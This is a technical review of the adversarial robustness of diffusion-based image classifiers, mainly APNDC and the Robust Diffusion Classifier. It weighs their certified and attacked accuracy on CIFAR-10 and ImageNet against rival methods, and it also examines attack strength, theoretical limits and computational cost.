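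Each figure is the best result over the three levels of smoothing noise, as is usual, so one row can mix different classifiers. For APNDC with 1,000 noise levels, the figures at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 come from a classifier with 91.2% clean accuracy, and the figure at 1.0 comes from one with 77.3%. The first presumably uses σ = 0.25, which cannot certify a radius of 1.0 for any image. Anyone deploying APNDC would have to choose between a certified accuracy of 70.7% at radius 0.5 and one of 38.2% at radius 1.0.

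### How the number of noisy copies limits the radius

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius, because its lower bound p_A is 0.001^(1/n) for n copies. A smaller sample lowers this limit, and it also means that the top class has to win a larger share of the votes to reach a given radius. For σ = 0.25, the requirements are:

| | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
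| Votes needed for radius 0.25 | 87.7% | 85.3% | 84.5% |
| Votes needed for radius 0.5 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 97.9% |
| Votes needed for radius 0.75 | Impossible | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Maximum radius | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Radii scale with σ, so at σ = 0.5 the same shares of the vote give radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

At radii 0.25 and 0.5, APNDC loses little by using 10,000 copies instead of 100,000, but at 0.75 the difference is large. To certify an image at that radius with 10,000 copies, at most three votes (0.03%) can go to other classes, while with 100,000 copies about 100 votes (0.1%) can. APNDC still certified 54.5% of images at this radius. The figure would probably be higher with more copies, by an amount that depends on how many images have error rates between 0.03% and 0.1%.

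The small sample explains little of APNDC's weaker result at radius 1.0. With σ = 0.5, the top class needs 98.2% of the votes at that radius with 10,000 copies and 97.9% with 100,000. Chen and colleagues suggest that the small sample could put them at a significant disadvantage, especially for large smoothing noise. In the table, however, the effect at a given radius shrinks as noise increases, because that radius is then further below the maximum, where the number of copies matters less.

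A more likely explanation is that diffusion models are trained to remove noise, not to give the same answer on every noisy copy of an image. Specially trained networks are optimized for noisy images, and some training methods explicitly reward this consistency. At radius 1.0, APNDC certifies about half of the images it labels correctly (38.2% out of 77.3%). DRT labels only 56.1% of images correctly but certifies 71% of those, possibly at a higher noise level, which would lower the share of votes it needs. Carlini and colleagues found a similar pattern with their diffusion-based method, which helped most when the noise and the radius were small.

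### How firm the lead is

APNDC's lead is smaller than it looks in Chen and colleagues' table. For the method of Carlini and colleagues, they list 73.8%, 56.2%, 41.6% and 31.0%, which is lower at every radius than Carlini and colleagues reported, and almost seven points lower at radius 0.5. Chen and colleagues took their figures for earlier methods from *DensePure* and say they match the original papers. But the caption in *DensePure* excludes this method from that claim, so the lower numbers apparently come from a rerun.

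The choice of comparison matters most at radius 0.5, where APNDC leads the rerun by 14.5 points, the original result by 7.7 and the fine-tuned version by 5.2. Chen and colleagues also list lower figures for SmoothAdv than Carlini and colleagues do (32.0% against 38.3% at radius 1.0, both without extra data), and they omit DRT and SmoothAdv with extra data. Their claim to the best clean accuracy depends on the choice of comparison too, because the fine-tuned classifier of Carlini and colleagues also reached 91.2%.

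Sampling error also limits the precision of the APNDC figures, which come from 512 test images. The standard error is 1.7 points for the certified accuracy of 82.2% and between 2.0 and 2.2 points for the other three figures. Carlini and colleagues used all 10,000 test images, so their standard errors are at most 0.5 points.

| Radius | Closest rival | APNDC's lead | APNDC's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
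| 0.25 | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | Carlini and colleagues, fine-tuned | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.75 | Boosting | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 1.0 | DRT | −1.6 | 2.1 |

APNDC's lead is clearly larger than chance would explain only at radius 0.5. Its lead at 0.25 is suggestive, and at 0.75 and 1.0 it is effectively tied with its closest rival. Chen and colleagues present APNDC as the first method of its kind to exceed 80% certified accuracy at radius 0.25 and 70% at radius 0.5. The 70% result is based on 362 certified images out of 512, three more than needed, so a different sample of the same size could easily have fallen below 70%.

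Other differences favour Carlini and colleagues and *DensePure*. Both use an ordinary classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a dataset far larger than CIFAR-10. This classifier reaches 97.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. APNDC does better at small radii with a single diffusion model of 55 million parameters trained only on CIFAR-10, while Carlini and colleagues use a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. However, this comparison does not account for computation, and APNDC runs its network many more times per noisy copy than Carlini and colleagues do.

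Chen and colleagues report the closest thing to a controlled comparison in an appendix. They repeated the method of Carlini and colleagues using a diffusion model from Karras and colleagues, the same source as APNDC's, followed by an ordinary convolutional network. Of 512 images, this combination certified 392 (76.56%), 306 (59.76%) and 210 (41.01%) at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, while APNDC certified 421, 362 and 279. The gap grows from 29 images to 69 as the radius increases.

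This is better evidence for diffusion classifiers than the comparison with published results, because the denoiser is much the same and only the method of assigning a label differs. It fits Chen and colleagues' argument that the separate classifier is the weakest part of denoised smoothing. But Carlini and colleagues' fine-tuned result shows that a stronger separate classifier would narrow the gap.

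### ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels

On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues tested only APNDC, with a shortcut that drops unlikely classes early. They had no published results to compare with at this image size, so they produced the figures for the other methods themselves. None of the methods compared used extra data.

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APNDC | 46.3 | 38.3 | 35.2 | 32.8 |
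| Carlini and colleagues | 37.5 | 30.7 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| *DensePure* | 35.4 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 18.6 |
| Consistency | 36.9 | 31.5 | 26.0 | 16.6 |
| SmoothAdv | 37.4 | 27.9 | 21.1 | 17.0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 37.3 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 15.1 |

Consistency is a method that trains a network to give stable outputs across noisy copies of an input. APNDC leads the best alternative by 6.8 to 11.1 points. Its standard errors are about two points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

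The test was also stricter for APNDC. To reach radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, it could lose at most nine of its 1,000 votes (0.9%), while the other methods, with 10,000 copies, could lose about 1.8% of theirs. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 copies, no image can have a certified radius above 0.62, so APNDC's figures at 0.75 and 1.0 must come from a classifier with a larger σ. That classifier's clean accuracy is 43.5%, compared with 54.4% for the one used for the figures at 0.25 and 0.5.

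On ImageNet, unlike on CIFAR-10, APNDC's lead is largest at radius 1.0, where it certifies 75% of the images it labels correctly. One reason may be that ImageNet images are larger, so the same noise per pixel hides less of the picture. The method of Carlini and colleagues also does better on ImageNet, certifying 55% of the images it labels correctly, compared with 42% on CIFAR-10.

The baselines are the weak point of this experiment. For the methods that learn from noisy images, Chen and colleagues retrained a ResNet-50 using default settings chosen for full-size ImageNet. For the two denoising methods, they shrank each image to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged it to 256 × 256 before classifying it. Enlarging an image doesn't restore the lost detail, so the classifier receives images blurrier than ordinary ImageNet photographs. With this set-up, Carlini and colleagues' method reached a clean accuracy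 of about 41%, half of the 82.8% it reached at full resolution with a stronger classifier and extra data.

The description also does not specify whether the noise is added before or after the image is enlarged. If it is added before, neighbouring pixels in the enlarged image share the same noise, which the denoiser was not trained to remove. If it is added afterwards, the radius applies to the enlarged image. Copying each pixel into a 4 × 4 block multiplies L2 distances by four, so a radius of 1.0 in the enlarged image would protect against a change of only 0.25 in the small one. A fairer baseline would use a diffusion model built for 64 × 64 images and a classifier trained on its denoised outputs.

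It is also unclear which network APNDC used on ImageNet. According to the main text, it used a model from Karras and colleagues for both datasets, but an appendix describes the ImageNet model as the same one that the denoising baselines used. The appendix is probably wrong, because Carlini and colleagues used a model without class labels, which could not work as a diffusion classifier.

Chen and colleagues suggest that APNDC's true certified accuracy may be considerably higher, especially on ImageNet, because they set p_B = 1 − p_A. With 1,000 classes, this shortcut can substantially understate the certified radius. Suppose the correct class has 40% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%. The shortcut gives no certificate because the correct class lacks a majority, but the full formula at σ = 0.5 gives a radius of 0.26. Using the full formula could also raise other methods' figures,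 so it would not necessarily increase APNDC's lead.

These numbers cannot be compared directly with results on full-resolution (224 × 224) ImageNet images. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0, compared with 38.3% and 32.8% for APNDC, but their classifier had 305 million parameters, extra training data and twelve times as many pixels. The same L2 radius also allows a smaller change per pixel in a larger image. Here too, their method loses its advantage at large radii, with 13.1% at radius 3.0 compared with 23.4% for DRT.

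Chen and colleagues write that they chose the small size because no class-conditional diffusion model was available for 256 × 256 pixels. This is questionable, since Li and colleagues had already built a diffusion classifier on DiT at that resolution. However, DiT denoises a compressed version of the image, so Gaussian noise added to the pixels would not match the noise it was trained on. APNDC would need a model that works directly on pixels, or a way around this mismatch.

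### Whether APNDC still leads

At radius 1.0 on CIFAR-10, where APNDC never had a clear lead, the earlier method *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) appears to do better. It denoises each noisy copy, then makes several versions of the result by adding a smaller amount of noise. A network trained on noisy images scores these versions, and their average score decides that copy's vote. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 43.6% at this radius, 5.4 points above APNDC. Chen and colleagues cite *DiffSmooth* but do not include it in their comparison.

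The summary of results in the introduction of *DiffSmooth* contains at least one wrong number or radius. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues list 48.2% at radius 1.0 and 53.0% at radius 1.5, but certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius. For CIFAR-10, they describe an improvement from 42.8% to 59.2% at radius 0.5, although several earlier methods had already passed 57% at that radius. If the 59.2% belongs to radius 0.75 instead, their method also beats APNDC there, by almost five points, whereas if 0.5 is correct, APNDC is well ahead at that radius.

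Two papers from 2025 make the order at smaller radii uncertain as well. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* observes that a denoiser's mistakes produce images unlike those the classifier was trained on. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised images grew steadily with the noise. The paper's method searches for noise that makes the denoised image as hard as possible to classify, then trains the classifier on the results. The paper reports a new state of the art in certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If that claim covers every radius and takes APNDC into account, a method that keeps the separate classifier has taken the lead from APNDC.

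*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) proves that the noise level can vary between images, rather than being the same for all of them, as long as it stays constant within each image's certified radius. One smoothed network sets the noise level and a second classifies the image. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' certified radii, and their error probabilities add up. On CIFAR-10, the method improved certified accuracy over earlier variable-noise methods by 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0.

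These gains are relative, so their size in percentage points depends on the starting accuracy. A 20% gain would raise 45% to 54%, about APNDC's level at radius 0.75, but would raise 40% only to 48%. The approach could also help APNDC, because the proof by Sun and colleagues holds for any base classifier. APNDC could use light noise for images that are hard to recognize and heavier noise for those that remain recognizable under it, which would reduce the trade-off between its accuracy at radii 0.5 and 1.0.

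The ranking on CIFAR-10 is therefore unsettled at radii 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Settling it would require testing every method on the full test set with the same number of noisy copies per image. For APNDC, that means almost 20 times as many images and, to match most other methods, ten times as many copies of each.

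## Accuracy under attack compared with what is proved

The plain diffusion classifier has no smoothing certificate, so the case for it rests mainly on its accuracy under attack. Chen and colleagues tested this in the paper that introduced the classifier, using 512 CIFAR-10 test images and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that needs no hand tuning. They limited the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5 in one test and an L∞ norm of 8/255 in another. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, so the second limit lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps on the 0–255 scale. A third test used StAdv, an attack that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their colours.

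| Classifier | Clean | L2, 0.5 | L∞, 8/255 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | 93.55% | 76.95% | 35.94% | 93.55% |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | 89.85% | 82.03% | 75.67% | 89.45% |
| Adversarial training against L2 | 95.90% | 84.77% | 53.32% | 5.08% |
| Adversarial training against L∞ | 93.36% | 69.73% | 70.90% | 2.93% |
| DiffPure | 90.97% | 72.65% | 44.53% | 12.89% |
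| JEM | 92.90% | 26.37% | 8.20% | 0.05% |
| Score-based generative classifier | 95.04% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images. The two networks here were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model. JEM is an older generative classifier. The Robust Diffusion Classifier is the plain diffusion classifier with an extra step that adjusts the image before classifying it.

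The plain classifier does well against the L2 attack but has only half the accuracy of the best trained network against the L∞ attack. The extra step removes most of that weakness. The network trained for L2 attacks is still the best against them, by almost three points. Chen and colleagues emphasize that their method does well against attacks it never trained on, whereas each trained network is much weaker against kinds of attack it wasn't trained for.

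The Robust Diffusion Classifier's L∞ lead of 4.77 points over adversarial training amounts to about 24 images. With independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be 2.8 points. It is probably smaller here because both methods were tested on the same images, but the lead could still be due to chance. On 256 images from nine groups of ImageNet classes, with an L∞ limit of 4/255, the lead is 58.40% to 56.64%, or four or five images. On 128 images from CIFAR-100, the lead is larger, at 53.12% to 42.67%, and the plain classifier scored 39.06%.

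The StAdv result looks too good, because the plain classifier's accuracy is exactly the same with and without the attack. The classifier's noise may hide small movements of pixels, or the attack may have failed on this kind of classifier. Raising the attack's limit until accuracy approaches zero would show which explanation is right.

### Raising the likelihood before classifying

Chen and colleagues call the extra step likelihood maximization. They had found that attacked images produce much larger denoising errors than an ideal model would give, and they wanted to move such images back to where the network is accurate. Lowering the error under the correct label would be the obvious way, but the classifier doesn't know that label. They lower the error of the denoiser without a label instead:

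1. Draw one noise level and one noise sample, and add the noise to the image.
2. Compute how the unlabelled denoising error changes with each colour value, and adjust the image to reduce it.
3. Keep every value within 8/255 of the image that arrived.
4. Repeat for five steps in total, then give the result to the diffusion classifier.

Accuracy under attack rises and then falls as the limit in step 3 grows. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to images drifting into other classes.

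The update rule in the paper can't be exactly the one used in the experiments. It divides the gradient by the sum of its absolute values over all 3,072 colour values and multiplies by 0.1. After five iterations with the stated momentum, the colour values would have moved by an average of at most an eighth of a level on the 0-to-255 scale. A limit of eight levels would then hardly ever apply, yet changing it affected the results. The code presumably scales the gradient differently.

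### Checks for misleading gradients

Randomized defenses can look strong because the gradient points in a different direction each time it is computed, so the attacker makes little progress. The plain diffusion classifier doesn't seem to have this problem. Repeated gradients for the same image had an average cosine similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. They were also about as large as those of adversarially trained networks, so they had not vanished.

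Chen and colleagues also trained a modified diffusion network directly to predict labels, using the ordinary classification loss. Its accuracy was 82.48% on clean test images and 0% under attack, so the attacks can break a classifier that contains the same kind of noise. This makes the plain classifier's figures of 76.95% and 35.94% fairly credible, although a stronger attack could still lower them.

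The Robust Diffusion Classifier is harder to evaluate. Its likelihood maximization already uses a gradient, so an exact attack has to differentiate through that gradient, which takes a lot of memory. Chen and colleagues could run the exact attack only on a version with one optimization step instead of five. They attacked the full version with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the defense normally but computes the attacker's gradient as if likelihood maximization had left the image unchanged.

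| Optimization steps in the defense | Attack | Accuracy under L∞ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exact gradient | 69.53% |
| 1 | BPDA | 69.92% |
| 5 | BPDA | 75.67% |
| 5 | BPDA, also keeping the unlabelled error low | 77.54% |

The exact gradient broke only two more images than BPDA, so Chen and colleagues conclude that BPDA is sufficient. This is reasonable for one step, but five steps change the image more, which makes BPDA's assumption that the image is unchanged less accurate. The rise from 69.92% to 75.67% could therefore come from extra robustness or from a weaker attack. Running the exact attack on all five steps could settle this, but it would need more computer memory.

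There is some evidence that BPDA can be too weak. In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report 53.52% accuracy under attack for DiffPure, using the same evaluation they used for their own method. In their main comparison, which uses exact gradients and averages over DiffPure's randomness, the figure is 44.53%. If both figures are for the same version of DiffPure, the weaker evaluation overstated its robustness by about nine percentage points.

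Likelihood maximization also depends on randomness in a suspicious way. An ordinary classifier kept 71.68% accuracy under the L∞ attack when its inputs first went through likelihood maximization with one random noise level per step. Accuracy fell to 2.34% when each step averaged over all the noise levels, even though both versions optimize the same objective on average. Chen and colleagues say that randomness smooths out the points where attacks succeed, and that it didn't distort the attack because they averaged gradients over 100 draws.

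Liu and Wei give a reason to doubt that defense. In their study of DiffPure-style purification, averaging over random draws did not remove gradient masking. They estimate that the purifier's randomness affected its output about 170 times as much as small changes to the image did. They address this by holding the random draws fixed during the attack. Their result may not carry over to likelihood maximization, but the same test would be informative there.

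The evidence is better when likelihood maximization precedes a diffusion classifier. With the original diffusion network, the averaged version then reaches 73.24% accuracy, compared with 35.94% for the classifier alone, and the random version reaches 80.07%. Most of the gain therefore remains after averaging removes much of the randomness, though these figures were also measured with BPDA. The headline result of 75.67% is lower than 80.07% because it uses a network that needs less compute and scores all the classes at once.

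RobustBench, a widely used public ranking of defenses, would not accept the Robust Diffusion Classifier. According to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, RobustBench excludes defenses that use randomness or optimization at prediction time, because attacks designed for such defenses often break them. The paper also tested a simpler use of diffusion models, in which a linear classifier is trained on the internal features of a frozen diffusion network, with the noise held fixed. This classifier was more robust to small perturbations than a standard network but still needed robust training to be competitive.

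### A later test with Stable Diffusion

*Struggle with Adversarial Defense?* (2024) reports AutoAttack results for a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2.0. With no further training, the classifier was 79.52% accurate under an L∞ attack of size 0.05 and 81.18% accurate under an L2 attack of size 0.05. A fine-tuned version reached 86.05% under the L2 attack.

These figures are weak evidence of the classifier's limits. Even on an image as small as CIFAR-10's, an L∞ perturbation of 0.05 can have an L2 norm of 2.77, which is 55 times the size of the L2 attack. Such a large increase should usually reduce accuracy by more than two points if the attack works well. The L2 attack is also only a tenth of the size that Chen and colleagues used. The paper describes a test set "augmented with the same attacks", which leaves unclear whether the attacker used the diffusion classifier's own gradients.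 Attacks reused from another network would be much weaker.

### An optimal classifier that has seen the test images

Chen and colleagues argue that diffusion classifiers would be completely robust if the diffusion model were perfect. They calculated the best possible denoiser for a finite set of images, turned it into a classifier, and attacked it with AutoAttack. The classifier kept 100% accuracy under both L2 and L∞ attacks. They take this as support for their hypothesis that accurate density estimation makes classification robust.

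However, their optimal model has the lowest possible error on both the training and test images, so it has effectively stored every test image with its label. Such a classifier is a kind of soft nearest-neighbour rule. When an attacker alters a test image slightly, the nearest stored image is almost always the original, so the classifier returns the original's label.

For a strict nearest-neighbour rule, an attack can succeed only if an image of another class lies within twice the attack's size of the original image. That distance is 1.0 for the L2 attack and about 3.5, measured in L2, for the L∞ attack. The 100% result, which a lookup table would match, mainly shows that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are rarely this close.

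An optimal model fitted only to the training images would be a fairer test, but it would probably classify badly, since comparing raw pixels with stored photographs is a poor way to recognize new ones. Real diffusion networks label new images well because they don't reach this optimum, and so generalize instead of memorizing. The argument doesn't establish how robust that generalization is.

### Why a generative classifier can still be fragile

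The score-based classifier at the bottom of the first table got every image wrong under every attack. This makes it the clearest counterexample to the idea that modelling whole images makes a classifier robust. It has higher clean accuracy than the diffusion classifier, and it follows Bayes' rule more closely because it computes the likelihood by integration.

One difference is that the diffusion classifier averages its scores over Gaussian noise, which limits how quickly they can change. But averaging can't fully explain the robustness, because the network that Chen and colleagues trained with the classification loss also received noisy images and had no robustness. They hypothesize that a network needs to learn robust features to denoise images, but not to classify them. The two failures suggest that robustness requires both the noise and the denoising objective, though two examples are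 weak evidence.

In theory, accurate likelihoods could even be harmful. A Bayes classifier always predicts the most probable class, so no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that such a classifier has no adversarial examples if the data fill the whole space of possible inputs. Otherwise it can have them, because an attacker can move an image to a place where no data occur, and the classifier's predictions there don't affect its error rate. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so a Bayes classifier for photographs can have adversarial examples.

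*Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) constructs two Gaussian classes for which the Bayes classifier's error under attack is close to one half. A classifier that first discards some of the information remains accurate. A simplified version with two features shows why:

- The strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- The weak feature averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

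The Bayes classifier adds 8 times the strong feature to 20,000 times the weak one and checks the sign. It gives the weak feature so much weight because that feature hardly varies within a class, which makes it excellent evidence. For a typical image of the first class, the total is 8 + 200 = 208. An attacker who lowers the weak feature by 0.02 changes the total to 8 − 200 = −192, which flips the prediction. A classifier that ignores the weak feature is right on 97.7% of clean images, and a change of 0.02 barely affects it.

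Noise has much the same effect as ignoring the weak feature. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to both features, the best weight for the weak one falls from 20,000 to about 2, while the strong one's weight stays near 8. This may be why diffusion classifiers do better than the score-based one. Their usual loss weights emphasize moderate noise, which hides the faint but reliable details that an exact likelihood uses. If so, a diffusion classifier should be easier to attack with the ELBO weight than with the training weight, which could be tested by attacking both versions.

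### A good likelihood does not guarantee robustness

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, proved that a nearly perfect generative model can still be easy to attack. Their counterexample uses two equally common classes in a space with many dimensions:

- Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1 + Δ. A small share, λ₁, lies inside the ball of radius 1.
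- Nearly all of class 1 lies between radius 2 and 3. An even smaller share, λ₂, lies inside the ball.
- The model is perfect for class 1. For class 0, it spreads the probability evenly over the whole ball of radius 1 + Δ.

In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, so the model's description of class 0 is nearly right. But the model puts too little probability in the inner ball. For example, in 100 dimensions with Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 0.001, it puts only 0.00007 of class 0 there. This is less than λ₂, so the model labels the inner ball class 1, even though class 0 is ten times as likely there.

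This mistake lowers the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because data almost never fall in the inner ball. But nearly half the data lie in the shell, within 0.1 of the ball, and an attacker can change the prediction for any of those points by pushing it inward. The model also assigns the attacked point a higher probability than the original, so a detector that flags improbable inputs will miss it.

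These classes have an artificial shape, and nothing suggests that classes of photographs have a similar one. The proof rules out a guarantee based only on how well the model fits the data, because a model that fits well on average can still make errors on rare inputs, which an attacker can find. The certificates for diffusion classifiers avoid this problem because they hold whether or not the model fits well.

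Fetaya and colleagues also found that likelihood training does little to make a model learn the label. Their models use about 3.5 bits per colour value to encode a CIFAR-10 image, or roughly 10,700 bits per image. The label accounts for at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 of those bits, about 0.03%. A model trained purely for likelihood classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2%. The diffusion classifier's low accuracy with the ELBO weight looks like a similar problem.

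Fetaya and colleagues attacked their own flow models, which convert images into simple random numbers by reversible steps and so give exact likelihoods. They also built a detector that used a likelihood threshold to reject suspicious images. On CIFAR-10, an attack with an L2 limit of only 0.13 fooled the classifier and passed the detector on every image. On MNIST, the same attack never got past the detector.

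Blending pairs of images from different classes helped explain the difference. The model treated the whole path from one image to the other as plausible for only 0.5% of 1,487 MNIST pairs, but for all 1,179 CIFAR-10 pairs. When Fetaya and colleagues put MNIST digits on backgrounds from CIFAR-10 photographs, the model still classified 98% of the images correctly, but it also treated blends of these images as plausible. They conclude that the problem comes from the large amount of detail in photographs that is unrelated to the class.

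### Replies to the fragility argument

The plain diffusion classifier's 76.95% accuracy under an L2 attack of size 0.5 is evidence that generative classifiers need not be as fragile as the flow models, which failed completely at about a quarter of that size. The theorem of Fetaya and colleagues doesn't apply to every generative classifier, and they cite the MNIST classifier of Schott and colleagues to show that such models can be very robust in practice.

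Fragility doesn't seem to be an unavoidable property of image data either. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) built realistic image datasets for which they could compute the Bayes classifier. They report that a support vector machine trained on the same data consistently learned a robust classifier. This support vector machine compares the input with stored examples using a Gaussian function of distance, similar to how an ideal diffusion classifier works. They saw the same trend on real images.

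In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived upper limits on how robust any classifier in a broad family could be to L2 perturbations, assuming that a conditional generative model describes the data correctly. The limits for two common image benchmarks were far above what the best robust models then achieved. This leaves plenty of room for improvement if the generative model is accurate enough for the limits to hold for real photographs.

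### Lower and upper bounds for different classifiers

A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound, because a better attack might break more images. For one classifier, the truth lies between the two. For diffusion classifiers at an L2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the bounds are:

| Classifier | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Plain diffusion classifier | About 0% | 76.95%, from attacks |
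| Robust Diffusion Classifier | None | 82.03%, from attacks |
| Smoothed APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 70.7% | 91.2%, its clean accuracy |

The plain classifier's lower bound is about zero because its average certified radius is 0.0002 with the training weight. If that average covers the same 512 images, their radii add up to about 0.1, so no image could have a radius of 0.5. Nothing has been proved about the Robust Diffusion Classifier, because likelihood maximization follows the network's gradient, which the smoothness proof does not bound.

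The 70.7% is proved for the majority vote of APNDC, while the 76.95% is the plain classifier's accuracy under attack. They are not bounds on the same quantity, so the small gap between them does not show that either classifier's proved accuracy is close to its accuracy under attack. APNDC's true robust accuracy could be higher than 76.95%, and the plain classifier's could be far lower than 70.7%.

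In the certification paper, Chen and colleagues say that their theory can "fundamentally address" concerns about stronger future attacks. It does so for the smoothed classifiers within their certified radii, but the robustness of the plain classifier they recommend still depends on attacks failing. Their preference for the plain classifier rests on intuition, which they could test by attacking APNDC in the same way. Smoothing could also certify the Robust Diffusion Classifier by treating the whole procedure as the base classifier, but it might classify noisy images poorly.

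### Converting between L2 and L∞

Much of the research on attacks uses the L∞ norm, while randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies the L2 norm. If no colour value changes by more than a, the L2 norm is at most a√D. An L2 radius R therefore guarantees protection against every L∞ perturbation up to R/√D. On CIFAR-10, √D is 55.4, which gives:

| Certified L2 radius | Guaranteed L∞ limit | APNDC's certified accuracy |
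|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.15/255 | 82.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 70.7% |
| 0.75 | 3.45/255 | 54.5% |
| 1.0 | 4.6/255 | 38.2% |
| 1.74 | 8/255 | Not reported |

A guarantee at the usual L∞ limit of 8/255 would need an L2 radius of about 1.74. The classifier that certifies 38.2% at radius 1.0 can certify at most 38.2% at 1.74, because certified accuracy cannot rise as the radius grows. With 10,000 noisy copies and σ = 0.5, the radius can't exceed about 1.6, so reaching 1.74 would take stronger noise. At σ = 1.0, the lower bound on the top class's share would have to be at least 95.9%.

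The conversion also partly explains why the plain classifier's results under attack are uneven. The L∞ attacker's perturbation can have an L2 norm 3.5 times as large as the L2 attacker's. Every L∞ perturbation of 8/255 is also an L2 perturbation of at most 1.74, so the plain classifier's robust accuracy at an L2 radius of 1.74 can't exceed 35.94% on these images.

Neither attacker is stronger in every case, though. An L2 limit of 0.5 allows one colour value to change by 127 steps, which the L∞ limit forbids. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to 0.33/255, which is less than one step.

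### What an L2 radius leaves unprotected

A certificate doesn't cover perturbations outside its radius, which include many small shifts and rotations of the image. The high StAdv score suggests that the plain diffusion classifier might handle some of these changes well, but an L2 certificate is not evidence that it does. Cullen and colleagues list other threats these certificates don't address, including hidden behaviour planted during training and theft of the model.

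A deployed system may certify an image that an attacker has already altered. If the change was no larger than the certified radius, the original image lies inside the certified region and would have received the same label. The certificate can't show that the change was this small, so the guarantee depends on an assumed limit on the attacker.

Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates give a reliable, actionable signal only when a certificate is missing. Attacked images may tend to have smaller certified radii because they often lie close to a class boundary, but a small radius is only a heuristic sign of an attack. They also warn that publishing the radius helps an attacker, who can skip the region inside it and start searching just outside. They recommend showing certificates only to people who already have trusted access to the model.

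Finally, the 0.1% chance of error per smoothing certificate hardly matters for 512 test images, but a service that certified a million images could issue up to 1,000 false certificates on average. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly could also keep trying until random sampling produces a false certificate. In the worst case, with fresh votes each time, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

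## The cost of a prediction and of a certificate

With APNDC, certifying one CIFAR-10 image takes at least ten million network evaluations, while an ordinary classifier labels the same image with one. In the certification paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that needing this much computation limits real-world use and leaves their method with "primarily theoretical benefits". The computation is also why they used so few noisy copies of each image.

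### Counting the evaluations

With K classes and T′ noise levels, one prediction by a plain diffusion classifier takes T′ × K network evaluations. A smoothing certificate repeats the prediction for each of N noisy copies, so it takes

N × T′ × K

evaluations. APNDC's single unlabelled pass per copy adds 0.1% or less.

On CIFAR-10, using 10,000 copies, 100 noise levels and ten classes requires 10⁷ evaluations, and using 1,000 levels requires 10⁸. Chen and colleagues report 10⁸ and 10⁹, which are ten times too high. Their figure of 4 × 10⁸ for *DensePure* also looks ten times too high. They break down *DensePure*'s ImageNet count as 40 × 10 × 10,000, presumably 40 repeats of a ten-step denoising for each of 10,000 copies. The same procedure with 100,000 copies on CIFAR-10 would take 4 × 10⁷ evaluations. If the figures for both methods are ten times too high, APNDC with 100 levels still needs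 a quarter of *DensePure*'s evaluations, as Chen and colleagues say.

| Certificate for one CIFAR-10 image | Noisy copies | Diffusion evaluations per copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising (Carlini and colleagues) | 100,000 | 1 | 10⁵ |
| *DensePure* | 100,000 | 400 | 4 × 10⁷ |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10⁷ |
| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10⁸ |

One-step denoising and *DensePure* also run a separate classifier on the denoised images, which the table leaves out.

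APNDC needs a quarter as many evaluations as *DensePure* only because it uses fewer noisy copies, since it needs 2.5 times as many evaluations per copy. Its highest certified accuracies come from the version with 1,000 levels, which needs more evaluations in total than *DensePure*.

### Running times

In their earlier paper on robust classification, Chen and colleagues timed single, uncertified predictions for CIFAR-10 on one RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card:

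| Method | Network evaluations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 1 | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 101 to 126 | 0.60 to 0.72 |
| Plain diffusion classifier | T × K | 9.76 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier | T × K + 5 | 9.86 |
| Robust Diffusion Classifier, scoring all classes at once | T + 5 | 1.43 |

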